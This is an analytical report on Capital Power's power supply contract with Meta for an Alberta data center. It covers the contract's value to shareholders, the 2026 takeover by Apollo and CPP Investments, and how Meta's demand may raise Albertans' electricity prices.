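Capital Power estimates that a C$5 per MWh change in Alberta's power price moves its adjusted EBITDA by about C$70 million, which implies that about 14 million MWh a year are exposed to the market. Meta's full block is 16% of that volume. If the contract fixes the price of the whole block, the same C$5 change would move adjusted EBITDA by about C$59 million, so most of the Alberta business would still depend on market prices.

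Investors usually pay more for predictable income than for the same amount of uncertain income. Suppose the block would earn C$71 million a year after running costs with or without the contract. An investor who wants a 10% annual return because market prices are uncertain would value ten years of that income at about C$436 million when deliveries begin. If the investor would accept 7% with the contract, the value would rise by about C$62 million to about C$499 million, an increase of about C$0.40 a share.

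The contract could add further value if Meta pays more than the same output would otherwise earn. The next table shows how much, assuming a ten-year contract that starts in two years, an 8% discount rate and the July count of 156.9 million shares, and ignoring tax.

| Extra income per MWh | Extra adjusted EBITDA per year | Share of 2026 guidance | Value today | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
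| C$10 | C$21.9 million | 1.3% | C$126 million | C$0.80 |
| C$20 | C$43.8 million | 2.6% | C$252 million | C$1.61 |
| C$40 | C$87.6 million | 5.3% | C$504 million | C$3.21 |

The guidance column uses C$1.665 billion, the midpoint of the company's 2026 forecast of C$1.565 billion to C$1.765 billion. The contract is worth about 4% of the July 8 share price even in the C$40 row, where the extra income nearly equals Alberta's average pool price in 2025.

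### How much was already in the price

The December memorandum had already disclosed most of the terms, so the main news on July 8 was that the customer was Meta and that the agreement had been signed. The signing probably mattered more, because it removed the chance that the talks would fail.

If investors had valued the contract at C$1.61 a share and given it an 80% chance of being signed, the share price would already have included about C$1.29 for it. The signing would then have added only C$0.32, or 0.4% of the July 8 close, and a share price can easily move that much in a day for no obvious reason. Investors could therefore have liked the contract even if the share price moved little in July. A large rise would probably have reflected hopes of further deals.

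Capital Power's long-term targets also suggest that the signing changed little. In December 2025, on the day of the memorandum, the company set a target of increasing its adjusted funds from operations (AFFO) per share by 8% to 10% a year through 2030. AFFO is its measure of cash available for growth, debt repayment and dividends. On the July call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked whether the Meta contract and stronger markets could lift growth above that range. MacIntosh pointed to a higher estimate of potential earnings but did not raise the target, and The Canadian Press reported the same range in November.

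### Analysts' share price targets

Analysts were optimistic about Capital Power before Meta was publicly named. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) raised its price target (usually a forecast of the share price about a year ahead) from C$81 to C$82 in January 2026, according to MarketBeat, a website that collects analysts' ratings. In March, Patrick Kenny of National Bank Financial raised his target by C$1 to C$75 and kept his "outperform" rating. Stockwatch's *Globe says Capital Power maintained at "outperform"* (2026) reports that Kenny was encouraged by "solid" fourth-quarter results and enthusiastic about the company's data center potential.

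In May, MarketBeat counted ten firms covering Capital Power. Two rated the shares a hold, six a buy and two a strong buy. Their average price target was C$76.56, 20% above the market price at the time. By July 8, the shares had risen to within 3% of that target.

Simply Wall St's *Is Capital Power (TSX:CPX) Fully Valued On Its Meta Data Centre Agreement?* (2026) appeared on an investor news feed a week after the contract announcement. The shares were close to fully valued when measured against the price targets from May. To expect a further rise, analysts would have needed a reason to think the company could earn more than they had forecast in the spring, and management offered one two weeks later.

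### The C$1.25 billion estimate

On July 29, Capital Power raised its estimate of the extra adjusted EBITDA that its existing business could eventually earn each year, from about C$1 billion to about C$1.25 billion. The higher figure equals 75% of the midpoint of 2026 guidance. The estimate assumes that contracts and markets turn out well, and MacIntosh gave no year for reaching the full amount.

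A machine-made transcript of the call, which contains some errors, gives two parts:

- C$400 million to C$550 million would come from contracts and plant upgrades. Most of it depends on American gas plants whose old contracts expire between 2029 and 2032.
- C$375 million to C$700 million would come from merchant sales, in the PJM market and at higher prices in Alberta.

The two ranges add up to between C$775 million and C$1.25 billion. If the transcript's numbers are right, the headline figure is the top of the range and the midpoint is about C$1 billion.

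Benjamin Pham of BMO Capital Markets asked what had caused the increase and whether it included the Meta contract. MacIntosh said that new contracts for existing plants had the biggest effect, because customers wanted to sign earlier as the cost of new entry rose. He added that the Meta contract had made part of the merchant business less risky, and that the company had become more optimistic about the spark spread, the difference between the price of electricity and the cost of the gas needed to generate it.

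MacIntosh did not say how much of the C$250 million increase came from Meta. If Meta paid C$20 per MWh more than the power would earn on the market, the contract would account for C$43.8 million, or about 18%, of the increase. To account for all of it, the premium would have to be C$114 per MWh, more than twice the 2025 average pool price. MacIntosh's ranking of the causes is therefore plausible even though the contract price is unknown.

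### What analysts wanted to know next

Analysts spent much of the July call asking whether Capital Power could repeat the deal. Maurice Choy of RBC Capital Markets asked if the relationship with Meta could grow beyond 250 MW. Dey was hopeful but mentioned no further project. An Evercore ISI analyst asked which sites were most likely to get the next contract and whether investors should expect it within 12 or 24 months. Dey named Genesee first, along with sites in Michigan, Arizona and California, but would not give a timeline. He said the company was trying to get the highest value from each unit of capacity, which could mean waiting.

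Mark Jarvi of CIBC asked whether Meta's commitment had changed talks with other customers. Dey, Capital Power's chief executive, replied that it had made little difference to the largest technology companies, whose interest in Alberta had been growing for six months. He saw more effect on smaller data center developers, who now had evidence that a major company considered Alberta a workable market.

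The Meta deal used about 2% of Capital Power's total capacity and has a modest direct effect on earnings, so analysts had reason to focus on the next contract. Similar contracts across the fleet would matter much more, but the company would need customers willing to accept its prices and grid operators willing to connect those customers.

### Public opposition

Pham also asked how Capital Power was managing opposition to data centers. He said BMO had been getting many questions about a recent poll by the Canadian firm Leger, apparently including whether it was affecting the share price.

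Leger surveyed 1,505 Canadians online from July 10 to 13, in the days after Meta's announcement. *Community engagement crucial as Alberta data centres take off* (Krugel, 2026) reports that 46% called data center development good and 37% called it bad. Four out of five respondents worried about higher utility bills. The poll covered the whole country, although Pham asked about it as a poll of Albertans. A proportional sample would include fewer than 200 Albertans, too few to learn much about opinion in the province or anything about opinion in Sturgeon County.

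Dey said he took the poll seriously and called it a warning that companies had to be "constructive and co-operative and collaborative". He expected support or opposition to be "locally driven". He argued that Capital Power had chosen a less contentious approach. Since 2023 it had concentrated on its existing fleet rather than on data centers with their own power plants behind the meter, which he expected to face the most pressure from communities.

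This argument has some merit, because a contract with existing plants creates no new smokestack, turbine noise or pipeline for neighbors to oppose. But most people in the poll were worried about their bills, and supplying a new data center from existing plants does not address that worry, because it adds demand without adding supply. Meta's campus will also have a plant behind the meter, so Meta is exposed to the kind of opposition that Dey hoped to avoid.

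Opposition to the Meta campus poses limited risk to investors, because construction has begun and Capital Power could sell the electricity to Alberta's power pool if the campus were delayed. Opposition is a greater threat to the contracts analysts were asking about. A county council can refuse a data center before construction starts, as Rocky View County did in 2025, and Genesee would need approvals for both data centers and new generation.

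By November, several American jurisdictions had paused data center development over concerns about pollution, water use and utility bills, The Canadian Press reported. Dey told analysts that this was making some gas turbines available sooner because the projects that had reserved them were no longer ready for them. Opposition to data centers reduces the number of potential customers, but it could also make it easier for Capital Power to get equipment for those that remain. Dey did not think large numbers of competing projects were dropping out.

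### Results for the second and third quarters

The Meta contract had no effect on the 2026 results, which depended on outages, acquisitions and market prices. In the second quarter, adjusted EBITDA rose from C$322 million to C$351 million, mainly because of two American gas plants Capital Power bought in June 2025. The company still reported a net loss of C$43 million, compared with C$131 million a year earlier. Net income includes changes in the market value of unsettled hedges, so it can vary widely even when the plants' operations change little.

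Capital Power's Alberta business was weak that quarter. Lower pool prices and output offset much of its gains there from trading and managing its plants. A fixed-price contract would have protected part of that revenue, which supports the company's case for signing one.

Capital Power's adjusted EBITDA was C$755 million in the first half of the year, so it needed another C$810 million to C$1.01 billion in the second half to meet its guidance. In July it kept that guidance and raised its quarterly dividend by 2%, to 70.48 cents a share, for an annual yield of 3.8% at the July 8 price.

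In the third quarter, net income attributable to shareholders fell 56% to C$67 million from C$154 million a year earlier, The Canadian Press reported on November 2. Adjusted funds from operations (AFFO) also declined. Dey told analysts that the company would seek more of its growth from upgrading and expanding existing sites and be more selective about acquisitions, describing this as "back to basics". The Meta contract fits that approach, though the company had signed it before announcing the change.

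### The takeover by Apollo and CPP Investments

On December 3, 2026, Capital Power agreed to sell itself for C$85 a share in cash, 23% above the previous day's close. The price values the shares at about C$14 billion and the company, including debt, at about C$21 billion, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Capital Power agrees to $14-billion takeover by Apollo and CPP Investments* (2026).

Funds of Apollo Global Management, a New York investment firm, lead the buyers together with CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money. CPP Investments expects to invest about C$5 billion for a stake of roughly 35%. OMERS, an Ontario pension fund, and Temasek, a Singapore-based investment company, are also taking part. CFi.CN reports that Apollo and CPP Investments will share governance of the company.

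Apollo was already Capital Power's partner. In December 2025, the two companies announced a plan to buy merchant gas plants in the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Apollo was to provide US$2.25 billion and Capital Power US$750 million, and Capital Power would run the plants and earn fees. By late July the partners had examined several deals but completed none. Dey told Potkins that Apollo had first approached Capital Power in the spring about buying the company.

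#### Conditions and timetable

Capital Power's board approved the sale unanimously, CFi.CN reports. Shareholders are due to vote in February 2027. The sale also needs court and regulatory approval, and the companies expect to complete it in the second half of 2027. The common shares will then leave the stock exchange, while the preferred shares stay listed.

Common shareholders will receive their last dividend on January 29, 2027. If the company would otherwise have kept paying quarterly, they will miss two or three dividends before the sale is completed, worth C$1.41 to C$2.11 a share at the current rate. Subtracting this amount from the offer lowers its premium over the December 2 closing price from 23% to about 20% or 21%. Shareholders also have to wait for their money and accept some risk that the sale falls through.

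CFi.CN reports that the buyers are targeting debt of about 3.5 times EBITDA. The C$7 billion difference between the two valuations of the company is about 4.2 times the midpoint of 2026 guidance. If that difference is all debt, the company would have to repay some of it or earn more to reach the target. Contracts that raise earnings without new spending would help.

#### An objection from a climate group

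Shift, a Canadian group that campaigns against pension funds' fossil fuel investments, opposed the purchase the same day. Its *CPPIB announces $5-billion investment in high-risk gas plant developer* (2026) argues that data center demand is uncertain, that an AI bubble may burst and that public opposition could delay or cancel projects. Shift also expects competition from wind, solar and batteries, which have no fuel costs.

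Meta's credit rating and capacity payments make the 250 MW contract one of the safer parts of Capital Power's data center business, provided the payments start on time. Plans for data centers that have no customer yet are much more exposed to these risks. Shift's warning about cheaper renewables matters most for the company's merchant plants.

Shift also objects that Capital Power's chair sits on the board of CPP Investments, which is a potential conflict of interest in a sale between the two organizations. Companies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the director out of the decision.

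### How much of the C$85 can be credited to Meta?

Apollo made its first approach in the spring, before Capital Power announced the signed contract in July, so the contract could not have prompted it. The memorandum was already public and could have added to Apollo's interest. The buyers agreed on their price after the contract was signed, so they could take it into account.

The contract probably accounts for little of the offer price. The C$21 billion price is about 12.6 times the midpoint of 2026 adjusted EBITDA. If the contract brings in C$20 per MWh more than the market would, it adds C$43.8 million a year, which would be worth about C$550 million at the same multiple. That is C$3.52 a share, or 4% of the per-share offer. This estimate is generous because it treats income that may last little more than ten years as if it were as durable as the rest of the business.

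Little of the contract's value belongs in the takeover premium, because the contract had been public for almost five months and shareholders could already take it into account when the share price was C$68.97. The premium was C$16.03 a share, or about C$2.5 billion in total. Buyers normally pay a premium to gain control, and these buyers may also have been more confident than stock market investors about Capital Power's future earnings.

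The cost of building new plants better explains the price. The buyers are paying about C$1.75 million per megawatt for Capital Power's capacity, while Greenlight will cost about C$4.9 million per megawatt. The comparison is rough, because the fleet includes older plants and wind and solar farms, and Greenlight's figure includes financing costs. Still, at about a third of the cost of new gas capacity, the fleet is attractive to an investor who expects demand to grow. Most of the fleet is in the United States, as are most of the contracts that management hopes to renew at higher prices.

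Other Canadian power companies were also combining. In October 2026, Emera and ATCO agreed to a merger that would create a utility worth about C$72 billion including debt, according to Law360's *Emera, ATCO Reveal Plan To Create CA$72B Canadian Utility*. Potkins says companies in the sector are making deals to gain scale and capital as data center demand grows and gas plants become more expensive to build. In the joint announcement, the companies likewise emphasized "long-term, patient capital" for growth across North America. John Graham, the chief executive of CPP Investments, cited Capital Power's mix of gas, renewables and batteries and growing demand across the continent.

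Meta could have influenced the price indirectly, by showing that a large technology company would sign a long contract for power from Capital Power's existing Alberta plants. Dey hopes for 2 gigawatts of data centers at Genesee, eight times the Meta contract, and buyers who thought even part of that likely could justify paying more. But shareholders had the same evidence from July onward, and the shares were still worth less in early December than on the day Capital Power announced the deal.

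## Will other Albertans pay more for electricity?

Other Albertans will probably pay more for electricity, at least from the second half of 2028 until the Greenlight gas plant opens in 2030. Meta's demand can raise the pool price and, eventually, household rates. Its transmission fees help pay for the grid's fixed costs, which leaves less for other customers to cover, but even a slight rise in the pool price would cancel that small saving.

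### Pool prices and forward prices

Wholesale electricity in Alberta was unusually cheap when Meta announced its data center. The pool price averaged C$162 per MWh in 2022, C$63 in 2024 and C$44 in 2025, as new gas plants and wind farms opened. In the second quarter of 2026 it averaged C$29.47, according to the *Wholesale Market Report* (2026) from the Market Surveillance Administrator, the province's market watchdog. Adjusted for inflation, June's average of C$17.36 was the lowest for any month since at least 2001. The July average was C$31.26, according to TC Energy's *Power Market Update* (2026).

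Traders expect much higher prices once Meta connects. The table shows forward prices per MWh for each year. The March and June figures come from the MSA, and the August figures come from TC Energy.

| Year of delivery | March 31, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | C$47.88 | C$46.55 | C$45.02 |
| 2028 | C$59.07 | C$62.95 | C$64.29 |
| 2029 | C$63.62 | C$75.25 | C$80.39 |
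| 2030 | C$66.62 | C$83.00 | C$84.55 (MSA, after July 8) |

The Alberta MSA attributes most of that quarter's rise in forward electricity prices for 2029 and 2030 to data center developments. Gas does not explain the rise, because the forward price of gas for 2029 fell slightly between March and June. After Meta's announcement on July 8, the electricity price for 2029 rose 5% to C$80.55. The price for 2030 rose only 1%, which the MSA takes as a sign that traders had already allowed for the data center in that year.

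The July jump for 2029 was about C$3.80 per MWh. That probably understates Meta's effect, since traders had known since November 2025 that the site had a 970 MW grid allocation. The full increase since March, about C$17, probably overstates it, because traders were also reacting to other data center plans, a new federal-provincial agreement on carbon prices and several days of very high pool prices in late May.

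Forward prices are also unsteady because few companies trade so far ahead. Power for 2029 cost C$80.25 in mid-January, fell by around 20% within weeks and was back near its January level by August. Nobody traded a full-year contract for 2030 until June 26.

### Why the years before Greenlight matter most

Meta's 970 MW would add about 10% to Alberta's average demand, according to TC Energy's *Market Update July 2026* (2026). Until Greenlight opens, the extra electricity has to come from plants that already serve other customers, from imports or from other new plants that open first. The MSA notes that companies can build data centers faster than gas plants.

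The effect will vary from hour to hour. The price was zero for 23% of the second quarter of 2026, usually when wind farms were producing a lot. Some extra demand at those times would cost other customers little. But the most expensive tenth of hours accounted for 61% of the quarter's average price, and extra demand in those hours would require the AESO, the grid operator, to accept more expensive offers to supply power.

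On May 25, 2026, wind output fell well below the AESO's forecast, and the AESO declared an emergency that lasted almost two and a half hours. Three gas-fired steam units with a combined capacity of 950 MW were idle because their owner had not expected to need them, and such units take 12 to 24 hours to start. A large data center would have made the shortage worse unless the owner had already been running those units to meet the higher demand.

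Higher electricity prices would give owners a reason to run slow-starting plants more often and bring back mothballed ones, such as a 400 MW unit at Sheerness that closed temporarily in April. Existing plants could therefore supply some of the electricity Meta needs, but at a higher price than Albertans were paying in mid-2026.

Greenlight could take over supplying most of the first phase's demand when it opens. This relief for the grid might not last, because the finished campus could again draw close to 900 MW from it. Traders did not expect prices to be lower in 2030 than in 2029, but Greenlight will run for at most half of 2030, and other data centers may be using temporary grid power by then.

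### Transmission fees and a household bill

The Government of Alberta estimates that Meta will pay C$196.8 million a year in transmission fees. Most of the cost of the existing lines and towers is fixed, so a large new customer reduces what others pay. The province expects the transmission part of household bills to fall by up to 6%. The fee estimate assumes heavy use of the grid connection, so Meta would probably pay less while the campus is filling up and after Greenlight replaces some of its grid power.

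The Government of Alberta's *Will my power bill go up?* argues that the customer who causes a cost pays it. That is true of the costs of Meta's grid connection and the Greenlight plant. But when the pool price rises, every buyer without a fixed price pays more, whoever caused the rise.

Suppose a home uses 600 kilowatt-hours (0.6 MWh) a month and pays C$30 for transmission. A 6% cut in that charge would save it C$1.80. An energy price increase of C$3 per MWh, or 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cancel the saving. The next table applies larger increases to the same home, assuming that its retailer passes on the full change.

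| Rise in energy price per MWh | Where the figure comes from | Extra energy cost per month | Net change in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$3 | Break-even point | C$1.80 | None |
| C$3.80 | Rise in the 2029 forward price after July 8 | C$2.28 | C$0.48 more |
| C$17 | Rise in the 2029 forward price from March to August | C$10.20 | C$8.40 more |
| C$43 | Gap between the expected 2026 pool price and the 2029 forward price | C$25.80 | C$24.00 more |

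Meta is responsible for only part of the last two increases. The actual transmission saving may also be a little smaller than in the example. Pembina Institute's *Data centres, rising demand, and Alberta's energy bills* estimates the saving at about C$1.50 a month for an average household, whose transmission charge was about C$25 a month in 2025.

#### The Pembina Institute's estimate

Neither the AESO, the MSA, nor any university appears to have published an estimate of Meta's effect on household bills. The only detailed figures come from *Footing the Bill* (Noel and Pickup, 2026), a paper for the Pembina Institute, which campaigns for clean energy. *Footing the Bill* estimates that the data center will add C$267 to C$462 per year to an average household's electricity costs from 2027 to 2031.

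In the analysis, energy costs rise by C$282 to C$477 a year, depending on how much the data center runs during peak hours. Transmission costs fall by an average of C$13 a year, and by as much as C$29 a year before Greenlight opens. The C$29 saving is larger than the province's 6% saving, which would be worth about C$18 a year on a C$25 monthly charge, so the result does not depend on understating the benefit.

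However, the estimate of energy costs looks high. For a home using 7.2 MWh a year, it implies an average price increase of C$39 to C$66 per MWh over five years. But Meta will use no grid power for about the first year and a half. If the whole effect fell between mid-2028 and the end of 2031, the increase would be C$56 to C$95 per MWh. The top of that range is more than the full price traders were paying in August for 2029 power.

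Retail rates could rise by more than the average wholesale price, because households use much of their electricity when prices are high and retailers charge for taking on risk. Forward prices could also prove too low. Noel and Pickup cite predictions by Capital Power and TransAlta that pool prices could reach C$100 per MWh within a couple of years, although both companies would benefit from higher prices. Even so, an increase of several hundred dollars a year from Meta alone would require a much tighter market than forward prices suggest. An increase of around C$100 a year, close to the C$17 row in the table, would be more consistent with forward prices.

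### What the Capital Power contract changes

The pressure on prices comes from Meta's new demand for electricity, which would be the same if Meta bought everything from the pool. The contract adds no generation to offset that demand.

The agreement could slightly change how Capital Power behaves in the market. Economic withholding can pay off for a large producer because it earns the higher pool price on everything else it sells. In the standard economics of forward contracts, selling power in advance at a fixed price weakens this incentive because the producer gains nothing from a higher pool price on the power it has already sold.

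Suppose a company can produce 1,500 MW at a cost of C$30 per MWh. If it offers all 1,500 MW, the pool price is C$50. If it holds back 200 MW, the price is C$60. The table shows its hourly profit from power it has not sold in advance. Profit on power sold in advance is the same either way.

| Sold in advance at a fixed price | Profit if it offers everything | Profit if it holds back 200 MW | Gain from holding back |
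|---|---|---|---|
| None | C$30,000 | C$39,000 | C$9,000 |
| 250 MW | C$25,000 | C$31,500 | C$6,500 |
| 650 MW | C$17,000 | C$19,500 | C$2,500 |
| 1,000 MW | C$10,000 | C$9,000 | C$1,000 loss |

In this example, a contract the size of Meta's reduces the company's gain from holding back power by more than a quarter but does not remove it. Holding back would remain profitable unless the company sold more than 900 MW in advance.

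The benefit to other customers disappears if Capital Power would have sold the same 250 MW in advance to someone else. On the July call, Capital Power described the deal as converting merchant generation into contracted income, which suggests the deal adds to its fixed-price sales. But the company usually adds hedges as the delivery year gets closer, so some of Meta's block would probably have gone to other buyers by 2028. If Capital Power sells those buyers 250 MW less because of the Meta deal, it will have the same incentive to raise the pool price as it would have had without the deal.

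The contract has a clearer effect over a longer period because few Alberta buyers commit to fixed prices for ten years, but it does not limit other producers.

### The advice to "lock in a price"

*Smith Tells Albertans to ‘Lock In’ Power Prices Before Meta Data Centre* (MacPherson, 2026) reports that Premier Danielle Smith has advised worried Albertans to "lock in a price" for electricity before Meta connects, while insisting that the data center will not raise prices. The two positions are hard to reconcile. A fixed rate can be sensible protection against volatile prices whatever Meta does, but locking one in before Meta connects matters only if the data center might raise prices.

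Alberta households can choose a retailer and sign a fixed-rate contract, often for three to five years. Such a contract protects them if prices rise more than retailers expect, but its rate already reflects expected increases because retailers base long-term offers on forward prices. On June 4, wholesale buyers paid C$60.50 per MWh for power delivered evenly from 2027 through 2029. A household with a rate based on that price would pay more than the expected pool price in 2027 and less in 2029. A three-year contract starting in January 2027 would end before Greenlight opens, while a five-year contract would last through 2031.

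The criticism grew after the Pembina Institute published its estimate on August 26. CTV News' *Meta data centre could drive up Albertans’ power bills* reports that EPCOR, Edmonton's city-owned utility, had told the AESO that connecting large users before their own generation was ready would "almost certainly increase electricity prices". Direct Energy, a retailer, complained that the AESO had not considered affordability when it decided how much temporary power to offer. Both companies were commenting on rules for later data centers, but Meta's will also connect before its power plant opens.

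The ministry of affordability and utilities accused the Pembina Institute of "fearmongering". It said the analysis ignored consumer protections and how higher demand attracts new power plants. Every Albertan can get a default rate that is fixed for two years, with a legal limit on increases. David Pickup, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that fixed rates protect people from short price spikes but said the rates change over time. A two-year rate must reset at least once between 2027 and 2030.

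In a statement to CTV News, the AESO repeated its view that new demand raises pool prices until the higher prices attract more supply. That supports the government's case over the long run, but it also means customers could pay more in the meantime.

The province's stronger argument is that prices near C$30 per MWh were too low to last, because they gave companies little reason to build or even maintain power stations. The MSA calculated that typical new gas, wind and solar plants would all have lost money in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was therefore likely even without Meta, and it would be wrong to blame the data center for the entire difference between prices in 2026 and 2029. But this argument implies that prices need to rise, so it doesn't show that bills will stay the same.

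Naheed Nenshi, leader of the opposition Alberta NDP, called for a pause on new data center applications. He thought the 6% transmission saving was "probably true" but warned that demand from data centers would raise the price of gas, making electricity and home heating more expensive. The government also expects new demand to support gas prices, but sees this as a benefit because Albertans receive royalties. If gas rose by C$1 per gigajoule and the example home's electricity rate rose as much as an efficient gas plant's running costs, the home would pay about C$4.20 more a month for electricity. In mid-2026, forward gas prices showed little sign of such an increase.

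On November 18, the government introduced Bill 42, which would stop data center companies from passing the cost of their power infrastructure to other customers. The Government of Alberta's *AI data centres in Alberta* presents this as protection for power bills. The bill covers the cost of wires and plants, but not the effect on the pool price. Noel and Pickup also want data centers to pay the full cost of the energy they use, and cite Quebec and Ontario, which are considering separate rates for data centers. Separate rates would be harder to introduce in Alberta because it has no regulated wholesale price to adjust.

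### How the market redesign could change prices

The new market rules planned for the second quarter of 2028 will replace temporary ones that limit producers' market power and keep certain plants online when supply is tight. The Alberta MSA's *Report on interim market power mitigation measures* estimates that without the temporary rules, the average pool price from July 2024 through December 2025 would have been C$54.37 per MWh instead of the actual C$46.96. That C$7.41 difference would add about C$4.45 a month to the hypothetical home's energy cost, more than twice its transmission saving. Customers will need the new market's safeguards to be at least as effective as the temporary rules, because Meta's demand will leave less spare supply and make it more profitable for producers to hold back output.

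The higher price cap could also add to bills. If power sold for C$3,000 per MWh instead of C$1,000 for thirteen hours a year, the annual average price would rise by about C$3 per MWh, enough to cancel the transmission saving in the example. *Revised REM Design Scenarios* (2025), a set of preliminary results from the consulting firm E3, found that higher limits on offers would make it easier for generators to earn enough revenue. Much of that revenue would come from customers, but they could get new plants sooner and fewer shortages, which would lower prices later in Meta's contract.

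Paying producers local prices adds another uncertainty. The Alberta MSA applied local prices to past market data and found that most of the wind farms it studied would have earned more in 2025 than they did at the single pool price, as would all the solar farms, combined-cycle gas plants and simple-cycle gas plants. Some wind farms in areas with crowded power lines would have earned much less. If producers earn more on average, customers will probably pay more at first, though local prices should also encourage companies to build where the grid has room.

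Forward prices for 2028 and later already reflect traders' expectations about these rules as well as Meta's demand. If bills rise in late 2028, comparing them with the previous year's will not separate the two causes. Estimating Meta's effect would require recalculating hourly prices under the new rules without the data center's demand.
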